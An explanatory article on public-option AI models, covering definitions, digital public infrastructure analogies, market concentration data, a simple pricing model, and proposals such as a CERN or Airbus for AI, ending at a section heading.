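# Public-option AI models as a lever for safety and competition

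## What a public option in AI would be

A public option in artificial intelligence would be an AI model that a public body offers to everyone at a set or low price, alongside private models that remain free to compete. The models in question are mostly the large, general-purpose kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text and can write, answer questions and produce computer code. A few companies build the most capable ones, known as frontier models. Advocates hope a public option would hold down prices, reduce those companies' market power and set a standard for safety. Critics expect it to waste money, lag behind private models or give the state a dangerous tool.

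The idea of a public option is older than AI. Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott, law professors at Vanderbilt and Yale, defined it in their 2019 book *The Public Option* as a government program that provides an important service at a reasonable cost and "coexists, quite peaceably" with private suppliers of the same service (quoted in Kahn (2026), *The Public Options Tool Kit*, a Roosevelt Institute guide for policymakers). Americans know the phrase mostly from health care, where it means a public insurance plan that competes with private insurers. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later volume of essays, Sitaraman and Alstott (2021) point out that the arrangement is common elsewhere. Public schools coexist with private ones, and a public library spares people from buying every book they want to read.

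In *Reviving Public Action*, Sitaraman and Alstott also distinguish baseline public options, which give everyone a basic benefit they can add to, from competitive ones. Social Security, the US state pension, is a baseline option, while the post office is a competitive one because it competes with FedEx. A competitive AI chatbot would cost much more than a baseline one, because it would have to stay somewhere near the frontier rather than just be good enough for ordinary use.

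### How it differs from other tools

A public option adds a public supplier to the market, and anyone who dislikes it can use a private one instead. With regulation, the state only sets rules for private suppliers, and with a subsidy or voucher, it pays for what they supply. Nationalization takes an existing company into state ownership, and a state monopoly shuts private suppliers out.

Some definitions are broader. Kahn counts direct government financing of private suppliers as a kind of public option, which would include many industrial subsidies. Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, in *Policy 101*, a Harvard primer, use a definition of public AI that includes utility-style regulation of private companies. The narrower sense is more useful for testing advocates' claims, because it requires an actual service whose effects on prices or safety can be studied.

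Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) argue in *An Alternative to Regulation* that public models and regulation support each other, because a public body that builds models gains practical experience that makes it a better regulator. They also acknowledge that an operator takes on costs, and possibly legal liability, that a regulator avoids, and that a public model may become irrelevant if it cannot compete with private ones.

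Sitaraman and Alstott do not think a public option is always the right choice. They told Robert Kuttner, co-editor of *The American Prospect*, that a single provider makes more sense in network industries such as water and electricity, because duplicate pipes and power lines cost so much. This complicates the case for a public option in AI, because some advocates of public AI describe the industry in similar terms. In *Public AI*, a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) write that AI shows the characteristics of a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. They point to the cost of training and the advantages of early scale. If they are right, a public model would face the same economics as any other latecomer, and the argument about water and electricity would favor utility regulation or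 exclusive public provision instead. If new private developers keep entering the market with good models, a public one looks more feasible but less urgent.

In the interview, Kuttner also asked Sitaraman and Alstott about public rivals to the big internet platforms. They doubted the value of a public Facebook, partly because government limits on speech there would raise constitutional questions. A state chatbot that declined to answer some questions would probably raise similar ones.

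### Where the phrase "public AI" came from

People in this debate often use "public AI" for what Sitaraman and Alstott would call a public option. The Public AI Network (2024), which campaigns for such systems, credits the phrase, "to our knowledge", to a June 2023 essay in *Foreign Policy* by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. The essay, also published on Schneier on Security as *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, urged Congress to develop models as well as regulate them. The idea was older: Vincent and colleagues cite a 2019 *New York Times* article in which Sitaraman and two co-authors called for a public research consortium. Later in 2023, Vincent and colleagues defined public AI as models that public bodies fund, provide and govern, and that the public can use. By June 2026 the idea had reached the opinion pages, where the Washington Examiner's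 *The government has no business in AI* (2026) attacked a proposal by the columnist Ezra Klein for a "public option" model.

### Built, governed, sovereign, part-owned

A model is publicly built if a public institution trained it, or if others trained it mainly with public money and public computers. It is publicly governed if a body answerable to the public decides its purpose, rules and release, whoever trained it. A model can be either one without the other. A research team could train a model on a state supercomputer, publish it and answer to nobody about what happens next. A government could also hire a company to train a model and make every later decision itself.

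*AI and Trust* (Schneier, 2023) emphasizes governance. Schneier argues that a public model needs political accountability as well as market accountability, so a company's free chatbot does not qualify, and open code alone is not enough. He allows universities and non-profit groups to build one. His essay with Sanders a few months earlier was stricter about non-profits because their aims can change without public input, as the two thought OpenAI's had.

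Whether a model is open is separate from whether it is public. Developers of open-weight models release the trained parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone can download and run them. Developers of fully open models also publish the training data, code and methods. Private companies such as Meta have released open-weight models, and a public body could keep its model closed.

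"Sovereign AI" refers to domestic control of AI, and whoever holds that control may be entirely private. *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), distinguishes stricter versions, in which every component is domestic, from looser ones, in which a government keeps some leverage over the foreign suppliers it depends on. Companies also use "sovereign" to describe running models on their own premises. Stanford HAI's *Sovereignty for Sale* describes a sprawling market in which private firms, including the American giants, sell sovereign AI to governments.

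Public shareholding is the loosest of these connections. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* discusses small, non-voting stakes whose returns could go into a public fund. A state with such a stake would share in the profits but have no vote on how the company's models behave.

### The layers of AI supply

A public body also has to choose how much of the supply chain to take on. The bottom layer is computing power, which comes from thousands of specialized chips in a data center. Most developers rent it from cloud companies. The next layer is the data that developers collect and clean for training, followed by the model itself. Somebody must then serve the model to users, which means running it on powerful computers every time a person asks it something. Applications sit on top, such as a chat window or a program that drafts letters for a benefits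 office.

Serving a model to the public is expensive, and discussions of public AI often overlook it. Sieker and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT cost up to $700,000 a day to run in 2023. They add that public supercomputers have to support many kinds of research and are not available for serving models. A state can therefore train a decent model and still have no way to offer it to the public. Publishing the parameters does not solve this problem for people who have only an ordinary laptop.

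Few advocates want the state to own everything. In their Schneier on Security essay, Schneier and Sanders leave chips, data centers and most applications in private hands. A public option can also exist at only one layer, such as computing. In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) give the example of Japan's ABCI, a public computing service open to researchers and to companies working on AI.

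### Degrees of publicness

Many projects mix public and private parts, so Sieker and colleagues grade them on a "gradient of publicness", whose six levels are combinations of three characteristics. Public attributes are features such as open access and the ability to work with other systems. Public functions are contributions to public goals, such as supporting research or civic participation. Public control covers public oversight, funding or production, and does not require state ownership.

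| Level | Kind of project | Example | Attributes | Functions | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commercial components with public attributes | PyTorch, a programming toolkit from Meta | High | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 2 | Commercial infrastructure with public attributes and functions | Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | High | Moderate | Low |
| 3 | Public computing | The EU's AI Factories | Unclear | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
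| 4 | Public components | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech | High | Moderate to high | High |
| 5 | All layers public except computing | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI | High | Moderate to high | Low, at least for computing |
| 6 | All layers public | Alia, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center | High | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The scheme helps identify what a project lacks, but it is a rougher ranking than it looks. Control decreases from level 4 to level 5, so the order partly reflects how complete a system is. Mozilla and the Allen Institute both rank in the upper half, although they are private non-profits. A model could also reach level 6 without being capable or safe, because the gradient measures neither.

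A model can be highly public without being a public option. Sieker and colleagues say that public policy should support alternatives to commercial systems and reduce dependence on them, but should not aim to build competitors. They also want at least one fully open model with capabilities close to those of the best proprietary models. Such a model would probably compete with commercial systems once people could easily use it.

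### Pix, UPI and Aadhaar

Public AI models are too new to have much of a record. Digital public infrastructure for payments and identity has a longer one. Policymakers use that term for shared digital systems, run or governed for public use, that many providers can build on. Three of these systems come up often.

Pix is Brazil's instant payment system. It moves money between accounts within seconds at any hour, usually at no charge to individuals. The central bank launched it in November 2020 and owns and runs it.

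India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) does a similar job by letting people pay from an account at any participating bank through an app of their choice. The National Payments Corporation of India, a not-for-profit company that banks own and the central bank oversees, launched UPI in 2016.

Aadhaar, India's identity system, gives each resident who enrolls a 12-digit number tied to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. Banks and government offices can check a person's identity against these records. A government agency, the Unique Identification Authority of India, issued the first numbers in 2010.

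People reason from these systems to AI because in each case a public authority entered a digital field at enormous scale, and the results can be studied. Pix offers evidence on whether a public system weakens private firms, including those that depend on merchant fees, the share of each payment that a shop pays to the companies processing it. UPI offers evidence on whether concentration returns among the private apps built on a public system. Aadhaar offers evidence on whether the state keeps such a system secure, and on function creep, the spread of a system to uses beyond its original purpose.

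Only Pix fits the definition of a public option closely. UPI is closer to a bank-owned system under public governance, and Aadhaar resembles a state monopoly because no private rival issues an equivalent national number. Lessons from payment systems may also not carry over to AI, since a payment system is useful largely because everyone else is on it, whereas people choose an AI model mainly for how good it is.

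### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is the extent to which a few firms hold most of a market. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. If four companies hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, so the index is 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. Under the merger guidelines that US authorities issued in 2023, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

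If a public model enters and wins a fifth of each company's customers, the shares become 32, 24, 16 and 8 percent, with 20 for the public model, and the index drops to 2,320. If the public model instead drives out the two smallest companies and takes over their 30 percent, the index rises to 3,400 and the two biggest companies keep their full shares.

The answer also depends on whether the layer in question is models or cloud computing. A public model run in Amazon's or Google's data centers might lower concentration among models while sending more business to the cloud companies, which Sieker and colleagues consider already dominant.

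### Four cases

The Financial Times' *Should the public sector build its own AI?* describes Apertus, an open model from public universities, as a rare case of fully fledged public AI. Such a model is publicly built, and it is also publicly governed if the universities, or a body above them, answer to the public for its rules and releases. It becomes a public option when somebody runs it as a lasting service that anyone can afford, rather than only offering it for download.

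A state-funded national champion is harder to classify. The company Cosine has announced Lumen Sovereign, a British model that it is designing with BAE Systems, HSBC and others and will train on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer. Thoughtworks' *Sovereign AI addresses the wrong dependency* puts the government funding at £500 million, but Stanford HAI gives that sum as the backing for Britain's whole Sovereign AI Unit, so the model's share is presumably smaller. If public money and computers provide most of the resources for training, Lumen will count as publicly built as well as sovereign. It would be publicly governed only if a public body had the final say over its purpose, rules and release, and it would be a public option only if it were offered to everyone at a set or low price.

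A government equity stake alone meets none of the definitions. A majority of voting shares could meet one, because the state could then direct the company's models, but this would be close to nationalization.

In the last case, a government buys a private model for its civil servants, and the public at large gets no new service. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) mentions US contracts with OpenAI for the Department of Defense and a 12-month Australian agreement with the same company. Sitaraman and Parek call this outsourced provision. They grant that it is quick but warn that it can entrench the dominant firms. Schneier and Sanders rejected it as a substitute for public development because a license would not give the public detailed insight into the model's training or control over it. A determined government could write some of that insight and control into the contract, but it is difficult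 to tell whether any has, since the terms are often confidential.

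## The case for a public model that competes with private ones

Most advocates of a public AI model want it to change how private companies behave as well as serve its own users. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier asks for a public option that would "serve as a counterbalance" to corporate AI rather than replace it. In *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) compare a public model to public roads and the postal service. They argue that it would guarantee everyone access and "set an implicit standard that private services must surpass to compete". Companies would have to match or beat it on price, quality and ethical development.

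The argument for a public model has four premises: the AI market is concentrated, this concentration harms users and democracy, a public alternative would be good enough for people to switch to, and private companies would respond to the prospect of losing customers. The first two, if true, are a reason to act, but regulation or antitrust might work just as well. The case for a public model in particular depends on its quality and on how companies react to it.

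### How concentrated the market is

Sanders and his co-authors begin with cloud computing, where they say Microsoft, Google and Amazon hold about two-thirds of the world market. That share has hardly changed. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts it at 61, 62 and 63 percent in the third quarters of 2023, 2024 and 2025. For the same quarter of 2026, Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports Synergy's figures of 26 percent for Amazon, 19 for Microsoft and 16 for Google, a total of 61 percent. Meanwhile, the market grew by 55 percent in a year, to $168 billion for the quarter.

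This market is less concentrated than it sounds. The squares of the three big shares total 1,293, and the smaller suppliers that Haranas lists add about 65, so the Herfindahl index is roughly 1,360, well below the 1,800 mark for high concentration. New companies are also getting in, with Anthropic and SpaceX in Synergy's top ten for the first time.

Spending on models is far more concentrated. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates in its report *2026* (2026) that businesses are spending on AI at an annual rate of $177 billion. Its findings, which the Chinese reporter 岳 (2026) summarizes in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, draw on a September survey of nearly 400 US business decision-makers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take 69 percent of that spending, up from 50 percent a year earlier. The split is even more uneven for API access, which lets a company's own software call a model.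 Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which ranks first.

Another survey, reported in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), found a different leader. Among 162 companies, OpenAI's platform was the most common main choice for building AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic was well behind Google.

| Market | What the shares measure | Leading shares (percent) | Approximate Herfindahl index |
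|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing, third quarter of 2026 | Spending | Amazon 26, Microsoft 19, Google 16 | 1,360 |
| API access to models, 2025 | Business spending | Anthropic 40, OpenAI 27, Google 21 | 2,800 |
| API access to models, 2026 | Business spending | Anthropic 55, OpenAI 31, Google 9 | 4,100 |
| Agent platforms, August 2026 | Companies' main platform | OpenAI 33, Google 24, Anthropic 11 | 1,800 or more |

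So the premise holds for models, at least by spending, but is shaky for cloud computing. The index may understate the problem, however, because it treats each layer separately. Sitaraman and Pascal's *The National Security Case for Public AI* describes a chain with one maker of AI chips, three big cloud providers and a handful of labs that belong to the technology giants or have ties to them. Google appears in every row of the table. But its share of API spending fell by more than half in a year, which is hard to reconcile with an entrenched oligopoly. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, similarly argues that the best models win most of the money but no company's lead is permanent.

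### What concentration does to users and democracy

Sanders and his co-authors expect AI to follow two precedents. In online search and social media, free services attracted enormous audiences, and users gave up privacy in exchange. In ridesharing, investors subsidized Uber and Lyft for a decade until the two had driven out competitors and could raise prices. AI might go the same way, but the prediction concerns what companies will do once their market position is secure, and the leading labs are still taking customers from one another.

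Sitaraman and his co-author Pascal, a former White House official, argue that companies with little competition and no regulation abuse their power and stop innovating. Defenders of big technology companies cite Bell Labs, the inventive research arm of the AT&T telephone monopoly, as a counterexample. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that AT&T was heavily regulated and that its regulated profits paid for the research. Their claim about innovation looks weak for AI at the moment, since the leading labs keep releasing better models.

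Their worry about dependence is more persuasive. They cite Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network, which he declined to make available for a Ukrainian attack. When a government relies on one supplier, the owner's views on foreign policy can limit what the government can do. This can happen whenever a buyer cannot easily leave a seller, even in a market with many sellers and a low Herfindahl index.

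Private companies also neglect some public needs. Sitaraman and Pascal observe that companies have spent billions of dollars working out which videos and advertisements to show people, and much less on improving veterans' benefits, because there is less money in it. Sieker and colleagues add that commercial rivalry has drawn investment toward ever more capable models with little regard for safety or public benefit. This complaint fits poorly with the others because it blames too much competition. A public model that made private companies compete harder could make this problem worse, unless it also changed what they competed on.

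Sanders and his co-authors concede that quick, strong regulation might remove the urgency of building a public model, but they did not expect Congress to pass such regulation.

### Why open models might not be enough

Anyone can already download capable open-weight models, many of them free, so a government needs a reason to make another. In Menlo's figures, open models' share of the text that US companies process rose from 11 to 19 percent in the year to September 2026, while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens (the word fragments by which suppliers charge), compared with about $0.70 for closed models. Chinese models account for 89 percent of spending on open models.

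Tan, Vincent and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that this supply is fragile and that open source needs public institutions behind it. Traditional open-source software thrived because any competent programmer with an ordinary computer could use it, change it and pass it on. Large models need more than that. The first round of training takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. The later training that makes a model useful depends on feedback from users, which private companies collect and keep. Running the model costs money every day. Closed labs learn from each conversation, while the many separate hosts of an open model rarely pool what they learn.

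Tan and his co-authors compare the result to a public library whose books are free but so numerous that nobody can find one without paying a guide.

Companies that release open models can also change their minds. Meta's license for Llama, its family of open-weight models, is restrictive, and Meta can revoke it. Tan and his co-authors cite a report that Meta will stop the series and turn to closed models, and they note that Alibaba ended free access to its Qwen Code tool in April 2026. People keep the copies they have already downloaded, so the risk is mainly to future models and hosted services. But the field moves so quickly that an open model soon loses much of its value if nobody updates it.

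They propose four principles:

- Public money should pay for running and improving models, as well as for the first round of training.
- People outside the big technology companies should be able to build on competitive models.
- Institutions that answer to the public should host and maintain the models.
- Private companies should make commitments on openness, safety and community control, by law if necessary.

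Their list of accountable institutions includes universities and non-profit groups, so it is looser than public governance in the strict sense.

Much of this argues for a public service more than for a publicly built model. If the problem is that open-weight models go unused because people lack the computers to run them, a public body could run the best one available, whoever trained it. Tan and his co-authors describe a non-profit that does something close to this, the Public AI Inference Utility, which uses donated computing power to offer Apertus and other public models for free. The best reason to train a new model is control. By the time a company publishes a model, it has already chosen the training data and made many of the decisions that affect safety, and a public host can only work around them.

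### How good the public model would have to be

Sieker and colleagues propose a fully open model near the frontier, which they call a "capstone model". It would be permanently open and democratically governed, and public funds would pay to run it as well as build it. Researchers could derive smaller models from it for particular languages or professions. In *European Public AI Policy Brief*, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) have since expanded the goal to a family of European public models at or near the frontier. They also want models to be served to the public from the huge computing centers that the EU plans to fund. This would address the shortage of public computers for that purpose.

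The white paper calls for staying close to the frontier without joining the race to it. It also warns that a costly model can become obsolete quickly, which makes large public investments in competing directly with commercial labs hard to justify. It is difficult to see how a public body would stay close to the frontier for long, but the paper suggests that distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, might help. The small model can compete with the large models of an earlier generation at relatively low cost, so a public body may be able to afford to follow the frontier at a steady distance even if it can't afford to lead.

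The American proposal has also become dated. In early 2024, when OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees, Sanders and his co-authors suggested a federal agency about as large as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion. Menlo now estimates that spending on model development is $102.5 billion a year, more than 60 times the proposed budget. Whether public bodies can build models that people will use has to be judged from existing projects, but advocates can no longer treat the cost as negligible.

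Funding also would not determine who is in charge. Cominassi and Bani warn in *Who Decides What Public Money Builds* that investment without public control "buys capacity that others will steer".

### Four ways it could affect private companies

A public model could influence private ones through four channels: price, an outside option for buyers, easier entry for firms that build on it, and a visible standard. These channels have different requirements. For instance, price pressure depends on the model's quality, while an outside option could work even if the general public never used the model.

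### Price: a worked illustration

A simple example, not meant to estimate real prices, shows how the price channel works. Suppose users differ in how much they value quality, and this value, v, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population. One company sells a model of quality 1 that costs nothing to run. Each user picks at most one model and gains v times its quality, minus its price.

When the private company is alone and charges a price p, a user who values the model at v gains v − p by buying. Everyone with v of at least p buys, which is a share 1 − p of all users, so the company's revenue is p × (1 − p). Revenue is zero when p is 0, because the model is free, and when p is 1, because nobody buys. It peaks at a price of 0.50, where half of the users buy and the other half go without.

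Now a public body offers a free model of quality s, somewhere between 0 and 1. A user can get v × s for nothing, so the private model is worth buying only if

v − p ≥ v × s, which means v ≥ p / (1 − s).

The share of users who buy is therefore 1 − p / (1 − s), and revenue is p × (1 − p / (1 − s)). Revenue is zero at prices of 0 and 1 − s and again peaks halfway between them, so the company's best price is (1 − s) / 2.

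| Quality of the free public model | Private price | Share of users who buy the private model | Private revenue | Users' total gain, before taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public model | 0.50 | Half | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | Half | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | Half | 0.05 | 0.425 |

The private price is always half the quality gap between the private and public models. A poor public model lowers that price by a fifth, and a good one lowers it by four-fifths. In every case the company still sells to half of the users, because it cuts its price just enough to keep them, while the people who previously had no model use the public one. Market shares would therefore look the same whether the public model was poor or good, and the private company would still have the entire market by revenue. Measuring whether a public model was disciplining a private one would require looking at prices.

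One complication for real policy is that private models improve. If the private model's quality rises to 1.8 while the public model's stays at 0.8, the gap is 1 and the price returns to 0.50. The public model still lowers the price, since the company would charge 0.90 without it, but users pay as much as they did before the public model existed.

Free or cheap alternatives to private models already exist. If people can get an open-weight model of quality 0.6 for nothing, the private price is already 0.20, and a public model of quality 0.5 has no effect. To push prices down further, a public model would have to beat the best open-weight models, most of which are now Chinese. A weaker one might still matter to buyers who refuse to use Chinese models for security reasons. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic earned more than any competitor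 in July 2026 although it charged the most, which suggests that many business customers see a wide quality gap between its models and cheaper ones.

The last complication is the cost of training. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that public AI would complement private investment, not crowd it out. In the example, a public model of quality 0.8 cuts the company's revenue from 0.25 to 0.05. Raising private quality from 1 to 1.2 still brings in an extra 0.05, so the reward for improving is unchanged. But the company can't stay in business to earn that reward if its revenue no longer covers the fixed cost of training. The more a public model lowers prices, the greater the risk that it crowds out private investment.

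### An outside option for buyers

A buyer who can walk away gets better terms. Sitaraman and Pascal apply this to the government, which buys a lot of technology from a few contractors. In American defense contracting, they write, projects run over budget and behind schedule, and officials return to the same companies because they have few alternatives and have already spent so much on the old systems. If an agency could build an AI system with its own staff and computers, contractors would have to be more careful about price and deadlines. The same staff could also tell a good bid from a bad one.

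This is probably the most modest and plausible channel. The government only has to do a particular job well enough to make its threat to leave a seller believable, without matching the frontier at everything. But it does have to own the computing capacity, because the threat is much less believable if the alternative runs on the seller's own computers. Sitaraman and Pascal complain that the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot program that gives researchers access to computing, depends on contributions from the dominant companies.

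The government would also benefit first. Ordinary customers would gain only if companies could not keep charging them more than they charged the government, or if the public service were open to them too.

### Easier entry for firms that build on it

Sanders and his co-authors see the public model as an open platform on which private firms would build specialized products. A start-up making a legal assistant could build on it without paying a potential rival for access or worrying that the rival might raise the price. Companies would then compete on their applications, not on whether they could afford to train a model.

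Established companies could also use the platform. Tan and his co-authors expect Meta and similar companies to benefit from publicly funded computing, because cheaper models shift profits toward applications. They mean this to reassure industry, but it is less reassuring to anyone worried about concentration, since companies with popular office software or a search engine already have the customers. A public model might therefore lower barriers to competition in models while increasing incumbents' profits from applications.

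Sitaraman and Pascal propose combining public provision with the kind of rules that the United States has long applied to utilities. Structural separation bars the owner of essential infrastructure from also running businesses that depend on it. American law once kept railroads out of the coal business, for example, because a railroad with its own mine would have favored it over other mines. Nondiscrimination rules require the owner to serve all customers on equal terms. Sitaraman and Pascal would apply both kinds of rule to AI chip makers, cloud providers and model developers, and would also restrict foreign ownership.

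These rules would protect a start-up that built on a public model but still had to rent a private cloud. They could also achieve much of what a public model is meant to achieve, even if none were built. Strict separation would probably force Google to split its cloud business from its models, which would change the market more than most public models could. Tan and his co-authors respond to the objection that regulation is the better tool by saying that it can restrain harmful conduct but does little to guarantee access. That seems right, although a subsidy for access might be cheaper than a public model.

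### A visible standard

The last channel is the most relevant to safety. Sanders and his co-authors want public officials, with input from citizens, to make the main design decisions: what data to train on, how to correct the model's behavior and whose interests come first when it might do harm. The model would be trained on public-domain works, licensed material and data people had agreed to share. The people who rate its answers would be employed under US labor law, unlike the Kenyan workers who suffered greatly from reviewing disturbing material for commercial projects. If the model worked well, companies would find it harder to argue that this approach is impractical.

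Tan et al. extend the idea to audits. They cite a four-level scale from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, on which level 1 means limited outside testing and level 4 means assurance strong enough to support an international treaty. Most private audits are at about level 1. Public funders could require deeper access, so that levels 3 and 4 became normal for public models and outsiders could ask why private ones fell short.

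But the comparison with the postal service fits price better than safety. Customers notice if a rival is cheaper or faster, but they rarely know how a company chose its training data or how thoroughly it tested a model before release, so the company loses few sales if it does these things badly. A public standard for safety would therefore need to be enforced, for example by regulators who wrote it into rules or large buyers who put it into contracts. The public model would also have to be safe itself. Tan and his co-authors acknowledge that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring need steady funding that volunteers and small institutions seldom have.

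## The case for public control of the most advanced AI

A public model that makes private companies compete harder could also make them hurry. For this reason, some advocates of public AI want public bodies to control the most advanced systems instead of offering an alternative to them. They worry more about safety than prices, and expect rival developers to take risks that none of them would take without competition.

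### The racing argument

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster for every team.

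In this example, two developers, A and B, each have a skill level that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own skill or the other's. A careful developer chooses a safety level of 1, while a hasty one chooses 0.8, which means a one-in-five chance of disaster if it wins. Each values its own success at 1 and both a rival's success and a disaster at 0. The first number in each cell is A's expected payoff and the second is B's.

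| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.32, 0.54 |
| **A is hasty** | 0.54, 0.32 | 0.40, 0.40 |

A hasty developer beats a careful one 68 percent of the time, and its AI then works four times out of five, so it has a 54 percent chance of winning with an AI that works. Each developer therefore does better by being hasty, whatever the other does. Both end up hasty, even though both would be better off if both were careful. Each then has a 40 percent chance of winning with an AI that works, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent.

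Armstrong and colleagues calculate that developers who can choose any safety level will cut it to μ / (e × n), or keep full safety if this comes to more than 1. Here μ is the highest possible skill, n is the number of teams, and e is their "enmity", which runs from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for the developers in the table. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, safety falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Adding a third team raises that chance to 67 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers it to zero.

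These numbers are not forecasts, and the assumption of a finish line is questionable. Several companies now sell good AI models and often overtake each other, so coming second rarely ruins a company. A company whose AI misbehaves may also lose customers. On the other hand, the race model leaves out everyone who is not a developer, and most of the people a disaster would hurt have no say in how much risk a company takes.

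The assumption seems more plausible to anyone who expects the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to decide the contest permanently. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some company leaders also act as if they were stuck in the bottom right of the table. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for more government oversight. These calls are only suggestive evidence, since established companies may like rules that newcomers find expensive.

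### What a public developer would change

Now suppose that a public developer always chooses full safety and is, on average, as skilled as its private rivals. Extending the model to this case, with enmity still at 1, gives these results:

| Developers | Safety level of private developers | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two private | 0.50 | 50% |
| Two private, one public | 0.48 | 50% |
| One private, one public | 0.82 | 12% |
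| One public | – | 0% |

Adding a careful public developer to the race barely reduces the danger, because it is so cautious that it wins only about 4 percent of the time, and the private companies keep racing each other. The danger falls sharply only if the public developer replaces a private one. If the racing argument is right, it supports merging developers or binding all of them with rules, but gives little support to an ordinary public option.

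A public developer that was far ahead could be safer. In a version of the model where everybody knows everybody's skill, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. But no public laboratory has a lead now. The model also suggests that public laboratories could increase the risk by publishing their progress. In the two-developer example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when the developers learn how skilled they both are, partly because a leader with a rival close behind has to take fewer precautions.

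A public developer could still help in ways the model doesn't include. For instance, it could give its safety methods to private companies, which would make it easier for them to be cautious.

### A CERN for AI

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a popular precedent for merging rival efforts. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage describes a "CERN for AI" that would pool the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian project to develop AI safely and in the global interest. He is not sure this is the right plan but thinks it deserves serious consideration. The project would stop its members from racing each other, but it would not stop anyone outside it from racing.

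Many people use the label "CERN for AI" for something smaller. The Simon Institute counted 14 proposals and three existing projects, according to a reply to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Some would build frontier models, while others would test models or secure computing power for Europe. The essay calls instead for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. This objection is serious because inspectors could in principle restrain every developer, whereas a laboratory restrains only those who join it.

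The European version has the most official support. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The think tank CFG argued in *CERN for AI* that Europe could not rely on foreign companies, or on regulation alone, to make AI trustworthy. CFG's later *Building CERN for AI* based its design on ARPA, the American agency whose program managers have wide freedom to fund risky research, and added measures for safety and democratic accountability.

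CERN's member states vote in a council under a binding treaty, while an ARPA leaves most decisions to its managers. An ARPA would move faster, but governments would have less say over individual safety decisions. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece in the news outlet Science Business, treats CERN's treaty as the standard and argues that the Commission's plans fall far short of what is needed.

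Chatham House, the British think tank, points out that a laboratory that only studied safety would also need privileged access to the companies' best models. Without a law to compel them, the companies could refuse.

### An Airbus for AI

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries such as Canada, Japan, Spain and the UK merge their existing AI efforts into a "Public AI Company" that builds frontier models. The precedent is Airbus, which began when European governments combined aircraft industries that were too small to compete with the American giants. The paper argues that a research consortium is the wrong model because it has little incentive to make products that people use.

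Each country would choose at least one national member, which could be a public laboratory or a private firm such as France's Mistral. The joint company would do the initial training, share computers among its members and sell a single product. The national members would adapt the models to local languages, run them in local data centers and answer to citizens and politicians, much as national airlines fly Airbus planes.

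Tan and colleagues leave the ownership structure open, saying it could be a full merger, a cooperative like the early Visa, or a federation. They are firmer that managers should make decisions based on what customers need. They want no permanent national quotas, and they want a plan for closing the company if it misses its targets. They cite Gaia-X, a European cloud project, and the battery maker Northvolt as warnings, because they consider both politically driven and commercially inefficient.

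These rules might produce a better company, but not obviously a safer one. Even with public shareholders, it would have to compete with ChatGPT and Claude to survive. However, the Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes reliable AI as an unmet need in high-value industries, which want confidence in a tool before they use it widely. If customers will pay for reliability, safety would not be purely a competitive disadvantage, which would somewhat weaken the argument that competition undermines safety.

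### A single frontier project

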